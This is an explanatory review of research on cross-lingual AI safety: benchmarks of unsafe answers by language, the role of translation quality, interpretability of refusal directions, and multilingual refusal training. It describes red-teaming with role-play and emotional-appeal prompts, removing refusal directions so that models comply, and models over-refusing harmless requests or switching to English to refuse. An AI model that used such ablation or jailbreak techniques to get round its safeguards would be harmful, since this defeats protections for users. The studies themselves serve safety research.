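English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a model has an ability of 1.5, a prompt has a hardness of −1 and α is 1, then P(safe) in English is σ(1.5 + 1) = σ(2.5), or 0.92. In a language where γ + τ is 1.5 and δ is still zero, P(safe) is σ(1.0), or 0.73, so the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 8% to 27%. The effect depends on α, which averaged 2.72 in the study. At that value, the same change in difficulty raises the chance of an unsafe answer from about 0.1% to about 6%.

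γ, δ and τ can each produce the same drop, so identifying which one was responsible requires comparing many answers. The formula assigns the change to γ if nearly every model does worse on nearly every prompt in Javanese, to δ if only one model does worse, and to τ if many models fail on one prompt in Javanese that they handle in English.

The formula can separate γ from τ only if some prompts have about the same relative difficulty in every language. Otherwise, adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language would not change the predictions. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose behaviour changed least between languages and held τ close to zero for them. They also built in the assumption that most other τ values would be small.

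This choice of anchor prompts is the weakest part of the method. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had a language gap. It worked well when the gaps went in both directions. But when half the prompts had a gap and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. With gaps modelled on the real data, it did better than chance at every level.

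The fitted formula predicted missing results well. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting which answers would be safe, compared with 0.89 without τ. Using only the prompt's language gave 0.53, barely better than chance. When a language was left out of the fitting, the full formula reached 0.875, but τ contributed nothing because there was no data to estimate it from. When a developer's models were left out, a simple table of how often other models refused each prompt in each language did slightly better than the formula.

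### Models that fail more often in English

English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many configurations are the same model at a different randomness setting. When the team used one configuration per model, English had the highest failure rate in six of 16 models.

The difference was largest for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For the Grok models that did not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models often followed the expected pattern, giving the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

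Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding, and it found them in only 2.2% of cases. Removing those answers changed the failure rates by less than 1 percentage point. But the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so it would have missed refusals caused by partial understanding. The team also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the affected configurations and confirmed that the English answers were detailed and compliant while the others were refusals.

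The reversal also appeared in a smaller test on XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. This time they included eight GPT configurations, and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. A developer's models can therefore show the reversal on one benchmark and not on another.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. They note that people wrote MultiJail's prompts in English, so the prompts may work best in that language, but they consider this an unlikely cause, partly because the reversal affected some developers' models and not others'. That argument is not decisive, since models could differ in how much they respond to clever English wording.

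In one comparison of three models, changing the grader affected the failure rates but not the models' order. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the grader, the failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration. DeepSeek stayed lowest, at 3.6%. Differences of a few points between models graded by different systems therefore mean little.

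### Faulty prompts in MultiJail

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. The team estimated quality mainly with automatic metrics, which agreed poorly with native speakers, especially in Chinese. Such noise makes a relationship look weaker than it is. But ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also showed almost no relationship with τ. Translation errors were too rare to explain most of the gaps, though they could still distort individual prompts.

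The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. That is about 11% in all, even though MultiJail's translators were also supposed to be native speakers. Among the prompts with the 50 largest gaps, six translations had lost or weakened the harmful meaning. In Bengali, a phrase about starting a car without its key had become one about warming the car, and a word for illegal drugs had become the word for medicine.

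These six prompts produced more unsafe answers than expected from their English versions. A likely reason is that the mistranslation made the request seem harmless, so the model answered it. If the grader then judged the answer against the original intent, it would have counted a reply to an innocent question as a successful attack.

The prompt about the car also affects one of the paper's broader findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, which fits earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. But seven of the 15 largest gaps in the dataset come from this one prompt, each in a different language. Without those seven entries, the average τ for theft among the 100 largest gaps would fall from 4.02 to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. The average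 for weapons prompts would still be somewhat higher, at 2.70.

Some of the original English prompts were faulty too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model is scored as safe for refusing such a prompt and may be scored as unsafe for helping. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between this ambiguity and τ, so it distorts overall failure rates more than it distorts the differences between languages.

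To look for cultural causes, native speakers examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, which may not signal danger in the same way elsewhere. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language. The sample is small, and a similar count for prompts without large gaps would make the result easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call culture a plausible but unconfirmed contributor.

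The study covers only models accessed through commercial services, and native speakers checked the translations in just three languages. The list of problem prompts also depends on the reference language. When the team repeated the analysis with another language in place of English, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared a little over half their entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but not enough to treat every entry as a fault in the translation.

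### Korean language and Korean settings

Translating a request about an American military base into Korean changes the language but leaves the setting American. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and setting separately. The benchmark, built by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. For the 670 that mention particular places or institutions, experts wrote four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). The other 565 have no national setting and come only in an English and a Korean version.

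Graders scored each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions about harmful content, giving more weight to more dangerous details. Refusals scored zero, and the maximum was 100. On the tasks without a national setting, 12 of 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. Switching the language to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, while switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

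For some models, the effect of language depended on the setting. Switching the language to Korean lowered the scores of K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both from Korean developers, by 7 to 8 points less in a Korean setting than in an American one. A test that translated the requests but kept their American settings would have exaggerated how cautious these models are with requests about Korea.

The graders' performance also varied by version. The combination of three graders that did best on the original English answers had an F1 score of 0.88 on those answers but 0.75 on the fully Korean version. F1 combines how much harmful content graders catch with how often their flags are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore used a different combination that performed more evenly across the four versions, and they found an effect in the same direction when people graded the answers.

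Some of the apparent safety in Korean was over-refusal. The benchmark pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, and some models refused the harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean. Refusals do not explain the whole difference, because 12 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did not refuse.

The results also depended on how the testers had developed the prompts. They had refined them against American models, using role-play, emotional appeals and other tactics that might lose force in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore rewrote every task as a direct request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to about 0.9 percentage points. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open models from outside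 Korea complied 6.0 points more often. Four of those five open models had scored lower in Korean on the elaborate prompts without a national setting.

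## What happens to the refusal signal inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it refuses in English, it may not represent the Yoruba request as harmful, or it may represent the harm and still not refuse. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the model needs more training in the first and may need only an adjustment in the second.

Researchers can look for the difference in open models, whose internal calculations they can read and change. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did so, and some of their conclusions seem to contradict each other. The studies mostly used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters released in 2024, so their results may not hold for larger or newer models.

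### Measuring harm in a model's activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers. The activation at the end of a prompt is the most useful here because the model computes it after processing the whole request.

To find out how harm shows up in these numbers, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

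r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result is the harmfulness direction. Dividing it by its own length gives a direction of length 1, v = r / ‖r‖, and the harmfulness score of a prompt x is how far its activation h(x) lies along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with harmless English prompts averaging (1, 2) and harmful ones (11, 2). Then r is (10, 0), v is (1, 0), and a prompt with the activation (9, 4) has a score of 9, much closer to the harmful average score of 11 than to the harmless average of 1.

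Many papers call r the refusal direction. In English, a refusal signal is hard to distinguish from a harmfulness signal, since the model refuses most harmful prompts. When a model answers some harmful requests, researchers can separate the two by comparing the harmful prompts it refused with the ones it answered.

A score that tracks harm may still have no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs. If removing the direction from the activations stops refusals and adding it produces them, the direction helps to cause refusal. A random direction of the same size is a good control, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

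### One direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present evidence for a shared mechanism in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful English prompts and everyday instructions with machine translations into 13 other languages. When they removed the refusal direction taken from English prompts, models complied with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had about the same effect. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

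These tests show that refusals in many languages depend on the same direction, but not that harmful requests in every language activate it. Yoruba was the clearest exception. Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention, and adding the English direction lowered that only to 28%.

Wang and colleagues blamed such failures on poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each prompt's activation is much closer to its own group than to the other. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, only partly support the explanation:

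| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

English has the best separation and the lowest compliance, but German has the worst separation of the five languages and almost as little compliance. Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the most compliance, so separation at that layer cannot fully explain compliance. The position of the harmful prompts that the model answered is a better clue. They sat between the harmless cluster and the cluster of refused prompts, and shifting their activations toward the refused cluster made the model refuse nearly all of them.

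Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B. On the six-class scale of Joshi and colleagues, Belarusian is in class 3 and the other two are in class 1. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse:

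| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| From English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| From Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| From Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| From Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The last two columns are hard to read because the model was already complying with most requests. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

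Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English refusal direction raised the share of Tajik prompts that the model did not refuse from 92.0% to 99.1%. Δ is therefore (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or 0.89, meaning that 89% of the original refusals disappeared. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

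Removing the direction derived from Tajik raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (Δ = 0.30) and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63). Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Some of the change could be general disruption to the model, since there was no random direction for comparison, but languages seem to share the refusal mechanism to different degrees rather than either sharing it or not.

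Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian. The shared direction can therefore produce refusals in all three languages, though much less reliably in the two with the least data.

Measuring only one layer can also make a refusal signal seem absent when it is present at another. The Bashkir refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but the two were more alike in later layers. For Tajik, the similarity peaked earlier.

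### Scores that rank correctly but fall too low

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) makes the strongest case that models represent harm without acting on it. The paper extEnds PolyRefuse to 23 languages, sorted by the Common Crawl cutoffs that Deng and colleagues used, and tests Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The low-resource average was 70.3% for Gemma, 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen.

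Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored the low-resource prompts with it. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse. The AUROC stayed high because it depends only on how the scores rank. Low-resource prompts also needed more of the direction added artificially before refusals peaked.

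The refusal rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the model that graded the answers had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, which could mean that it detected the harm but didn't refuse, or that it could hardly use the language.

### A gate built from the existing signal

If the scores are merely too low, it should be possible to correct them without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small add-on, which they call a latent gate, to do this. It works in three steps:

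1. It reduces the prompt's activation to ten numbers, using the ten main axes of the harmfulness directions from high-resource languages.
2. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns the ten numbers into one score and compares it with a threshold. The team set the threshold with the high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the gate adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer. If not, it removes the direction, to keep the model from refusing harmless requests.

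The team judged the gate by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, the results were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
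| Latent gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The team adapted two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, to use the same data. CAST did no better than the unmodified models and AdaSteer did much worse, so the gate's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is more informative than its lead over these two methods. Even with the gate, the models failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts.

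The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, the gate raised selectivity for Qwen and Gemma but lowered it for Llama, from 26.6 to 19.0. Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 32.5% to about 24%. The design carries this risk because the gate removes the refusal signal from any harmful prompt it misclassifies as harmless. With the 64 examples, Llama's selectivity rose to 41.5.

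The remaining failures differed by model. For Gemma, 93.7% were harmful prompts that the gate had classified as harmless. For Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the gate had classified correctly but the model did not refuse, even after the gate added the direction. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between these two types. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma most. Many of Qwen's failures occur after the gate has detected the harm, and some of them may be garbled answers.

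In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke down activations from the same three model families into many separate features, then compared the features that predicted harmful answers with those that identified the language. In Llama and Qwen, the two kinds pointed in increasingly similar directions in the late layers, while in Gemma they stayed largely separate. This could help explain why Gemma's safety carries over best to other languages, but the study covered only eight widely used languages and didn't test less common ones, where the safety gap is largest.

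### Where harm and refusal come apart

A study of a larger model supports the idea that the failure to refuse can occur after the model detects the harm. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major languages of India. They paired each of 100 harmful prompts with a closely matched harmless one and translated the pairs into five Indian languages.

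In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions in English and in the Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the directions had lengths between 22 and 25, compared with 37.4 in English.

Kompella and Mahajan also compared the prompts that the model refused with those it answered. The resulting refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it was strongest near the end of the network. Harm and refusal were therefore separate signals in this model, and the refusal signal appeared later.

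They then took harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered, and added the harmfulness direction at each step as it wrote a new reply. The model refused 65% of them, along with 4% of the harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in only about 13% of the harmful cases. This suggests that the harm signal influences refusal, but was often too weak in these languages to cause it.

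The model's structure may explain this. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. The subnetworks most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all by the last layer. The model may therefore rely on different subnetworks in each language to turn a shared signal into a refusal. This is only a correlation, and the detailed evidence comes from one model.

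### Less than a tenth of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected and versions that those speakers had adapted to local culture. For each language, they calculated a harmfulness direction and asked how much of the English one it contained:

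retained = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

A value of 100% means that harm moves the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. For translated prompts, the value was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27.3% for Swahili in Llama. Adapting the prompts to local culture made little difference.

Harmful prompts can still be distinguishable from harmless ones when the retained share is low. In the earlier example, the English direction was (10, 0). If harmless prompts in another language average (1, 5) and harmful ones average (1.5, 8), the direction in that language is (0.5, 3), and the retained share is (10 × 0.5 + 0 × 3) / 100, or 5%.

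Suppose also that the model refuses when the English score passes 6, halfway between the two English averages. Almost no harmful prompt in the other language will get there, since they average 1.5. Whether the signal is still usable depends on how much individual scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (spread × √2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The gap here is 0.5. With a spread of 0.1, the AUROC is nearly 1, and moving the threshold from 6 to 1.25 would separate the prompts almost perfectly. With a spread of 1, it is about 0.64, and no threshold would work well.

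A model can retain 5% of the English signal, as Oppong and colleagues found, and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, as Aziz and colleagues found. A classifier trained in the other language could do better by using the second number, where the gap is 3. Even with a spread of 1, that number alone gives an AUROC of about 0.98.

However, this cannot reconcile all of the results. Six of the 12 values for translated prompts were negative, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. In Llama, the value for Amharic was −7.4%, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic prompts scored higher than safe ones in the same model.

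The choice of safe prompts is the most likely reason. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different dataset for almost every language, including a collection of English and Twi parallel text. Subtracting the safe prompts' average removes whatever they share with the harmful prompts, but leaves any difference in topic or format mixed in with the difference in harm.

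As an invented example, suppose harm adds 1 along the first axis in both languages, while unrelated differences between the datasets add 4 along the second axis in English and 4 along the third in Twi. The directions are then (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4), and the retained share is only 1/17, or about 6%, even though harm has the same effect in both languages.

The same problem affects another of their findings, that the directions for translated and culturally adapted prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Both calculations subtract the same safe prompts, which makes the resulting directions more similar.

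With matched prompts, a model can retain much more of the English refusal signal in other languages. The lengths and angles that Kompella and Mahajan report imply that the model they tested kept between 53% and 60% of the signal in the Indian languages. But that model was built for those languages, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from matching the prompts.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they did not intervene on the activations. They also warn that splitting Amharic into many small tokens may distort the measurements. Native speakers found repetition, switches into other languages and corrupted Amharic script in the models' answers, so some of the missing signal may reflect the models' poor understanding of Amharic in general.

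### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The most direct challenge to Aziz and colleagues also concerns the choice of harmless prompts. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) point out that the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. A classifier can therefore separate the two by topic or wording without representing harm. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on a similar set.

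A stricter test uses hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. Balani and Panda took theirs from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a prompt set written to detect over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. They used 200 prompts as harmful and 250 as harmless, which matches the original set, so the error seems to be only in their description.

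They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to translations in nine languages, which they grouped according to the training data of the translation model they used. The average AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B, and the drops for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were:

| Languages | Easy negatives | Hard negatives | Drop | Drop in Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
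| High-resource: Spanish, Mandarin, French | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Mid-resource: Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Low-resource: Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.276 | 0.251 |

The low-resource languages scored almost as well as English with easy negatives, but with hard negatives Swahili and Telugu fell to about 0.79 in Qwen, and Amharic fell to 0.56, barely distinguishable from chance.

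However, the harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, from AdvBench instructions to the unsafe questions in XSTest. The drop therefore measures the combined effect of changing both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

The classifier had also trained on the English originals of the prompts it later saw in translation. With only 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers for each, it could have learned features of individual prompts. It may have scored high in French partly because a French prompt produces nearly the same activation as its English original, and low in Amharic partly because the model does not match translations as closely in that language. The English scores do not have this problem, because Balani and Panda tested the classifier on English prompts it had not seen.

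Translation errors are a particular concern with XSTest because a single mistranslated word can turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one or the reverse. Balani and Panda compared Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, whose back-translations were about equally close to the English, and found that Telugu's drop was still five to ten times as large as the other two. But their measure of closeness averages over all the text, so it could miss errors in the few words that determine whether a prompt is safe.

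They also report that the link between resource level and the drop remained statistically significant after they controlled for translation quality, with p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya. Those p-values do not adjust the degrees of freedom for the control variable. With that correction they become about 0.056 and 0.049, so only Aya's stays below the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The pattern is still striking in both models, but nine languages are too few to establish it firmly.

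The case for the latent gate has an important gap. Aziz and colleagues tested the gate on harmful prompts from other benchmarks, including MultiJail, but the harmless prompts in those tests still came from PolyRefuse or were translations of the same kind of instruction. The gate's selectivity of 54.5 on everyday requests could be much lower on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) came closer to testing whether harm can be detected at all in a given language by training a separate classifier for each one. They replaced the harmful phrases in 385 AdvBench prompts with harmless ones, keeping the length and structure, and translated both versions into 17 languages. In three small models, the classifiers' AUROC stayed at or above 0.85 in every language except some of the rarest. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the late layers.

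The Swahili results show how the two kinds of failure differ. In *Minionese*, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests translated into Swahili, yet a classifier trained on Swahili activations could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. When Balani and Panda tested the same model, a classifier trained on English scored only 0.79 on Swahili. Harmfulness may therefore be detectable in Swahili activations, but partly along a different direction than in English, as in the example where most of the signal lay along the second axis. The tests also differ in difficulty, because Ifebi and colleagues removed alarming words from their harmless prompts, while XSTest keeps them.

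Together, the studies suggest that the models probably retain some information about harm in most of the languages tested. A complete absence is more plausible in the rarest languages, where the models may barely understand the request. In languages between English and the rarest ones, the signal is often present but weaker than in English. A weak signal can be enough to distinguish a bomb threat from a recipe but not killing a computer process from killing a person.

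### Tokenizer fertility as a cause

One possible reason for the weaker signal is that tokenizers cut low-resource languages into more pieces. The model must assemble each word from fragments, and less of the meaning may reach the end of the prompt, where researchers measure harm. Balani and Panda found that Qwen used 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu for each word of the English original.

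Languages with higher fertility tended to lose more AUROC under hard negatives. The correlation was 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, though only the Aya correlation was statistically significant. Once Balani and Panda controlled for both resource level and translation quality, fertility was no longer a significant predictor in either model. Resource level was not significant either once they controlled for fertility. With nine languages, the analysis cannot separate the effects of high fertility and low resource level, which usually occur together.

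Results for individual languages are also evidence against fertility as the main cause. Hindi needs 5.34 tokens per English word in Qwen, slightly more than Amharic, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Telugu has the highest fertility of all, but its AUROC fell by half as much as Amharic's.

Research on other abilities has the same difficulty. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy on exam questions fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, which covered ten models and five subjects. It cautions that languages with little training data also tend to have high fertility, so the relationship probably reflects both.

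Evidence from a larger sample of languages suggests that the amount of training data matters more than tokenization. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured a different direction, one associated with a model's usual behaviour as an assistant, in 30 languages. A language's share of Common Crawl still predicted the strength of that direction after controlling for fertility (the average number of tokens per word), while fertility did not predict it after controlling for the share. Fertility still had a smaller association with how closely the direction matched the English one. These relationships have not been tested for the harmfulness direction.

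To test this more directly, Balani and Panda suggest giving a model a larger vocabulary for languages such as Telugu and Amharic, which would lower fertility (the number of tokens per word), and then repeating the test with hard negatives. If high fertility weakens the refusal signal, the drop in AUROC should shrink.

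## Training refusal in many languages

When a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Swahili, one remedy is to train it to refuse them in Swahili too, though early results with this approach were discouraging. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to the same malicious prompts in higher- and lower-resource languages, then tested whether training could make models safer. Training in high-resource languages did, but training in lower-resource languages hardly helped. One possible explanation is that a model must be fairly proficient in a language before it can learn to refuse in it.

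Later studies with newer models got much larger improvements in languages with little data. Their results differ on how much of the training has to be in those languages, and in some cases the training also made models worse at handling harmless requests and at other tasks.

### Example refusals and preference pairs

Developers often teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with good refusals, which makes each token of those refusals more likely. This data contains no examples of responses the model should avoid.

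The second stage, preference optimisation, uses two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Some methods first train a reward model on such pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

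Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before DPO began, σ again turns a number into a probability, and β is a scaling constant. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely as before and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the difference in brackets is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

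The formula does not refer to language. If every pair is in English, training acts directly only on answers to English prompts. Any change in the model's answers to Latvian prompts has to come through weights it uses for both languages.

### English examples against twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how far training on English examples carries over to other languages. They started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction other developers had removed. These models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test prompts. Both had once learned to refuse, and removing one direction may leave much of that learning intact, so retraining them could be easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time.

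The team's dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. Language models wrote harmful questions directly in each language, following a list of 14 kinds of crime and 10 styles of attack, and the team kept only those that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. To make the pairs for DPO, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a refusal for each question, and a version of the model with the effects of refusal training removed wrote a harmful answer.

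Krasnodębska and colleagues call six of the languages low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All six have far more text online than Swahili or Yoruba, so the results may not extend to the languages where refusal fails most often. The table shows the attack success rates after training on four mixes of data:

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
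|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

The balanced mix was clearly best for the 70B model. Attack success rates were 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training, but 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training.

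The 8B model shows the reverse in the low-resource languages, where its rate was 3.29% after English-only training and 5.98% after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their own figures it was the worst of the four mixes for the 8B model, averaged over all 12 languages.

The balanced set is also twelve times as large as the English one, so the 70B model may have improved because it saw more languages, because it saw more examples, or both. A set of 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages would have separated the two explanations.

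A further experiment with the 8B model is closer to a fair comparison because each run used the pairs from a single language. Training on English pairs was the most effective, with an average attack success rate of 2.5% across all 12 languages, and training on Latvian pairs was the least, with 20.8%. After training on Latvian pairs, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English prompts. In seven of the 11 other languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found two years earlier.

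Part of English's advantage may come from the language of the replies. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, so the 8B model may have learned to switch to English and refuse there. Someone who reads only Slovak would not understand that refusal. The 70B model kept answering in the user's language under every training mix.

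The test prompts come from the same generator as the training prompts and cover the same crimes and styles, so every mix probably scored better than it would have on different prompts. On two other benchmarks, which measure toxic language, all the trained models scored below 5%, compared with about 20% before training. The harm to general knowledge was small, as most scores on a multilingual exam fell by less than 0.6 percentage points.

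### Building the data from templates

Collecting harmful prompts from native speakers is slow and expensive. Neuwinger and colleagues built prompts from templates instead. They used such prompts to test eight open models, but they designed the method mainly to produce training data. With it, they turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into MSafeTemp, a dataset of 1.8 million training and test prompts in 44 languages.

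As with the test prompts, a generator model, Gemma-4-31B, cuts out the harmful terms to leave a template, translates the template and fills the gaps in the new language. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, reviews each stage. It first checks that the template makes sense on its own and keeps the original intent. It then compares the translation with the original, and the generator repairs only the phrases that the judge flags.

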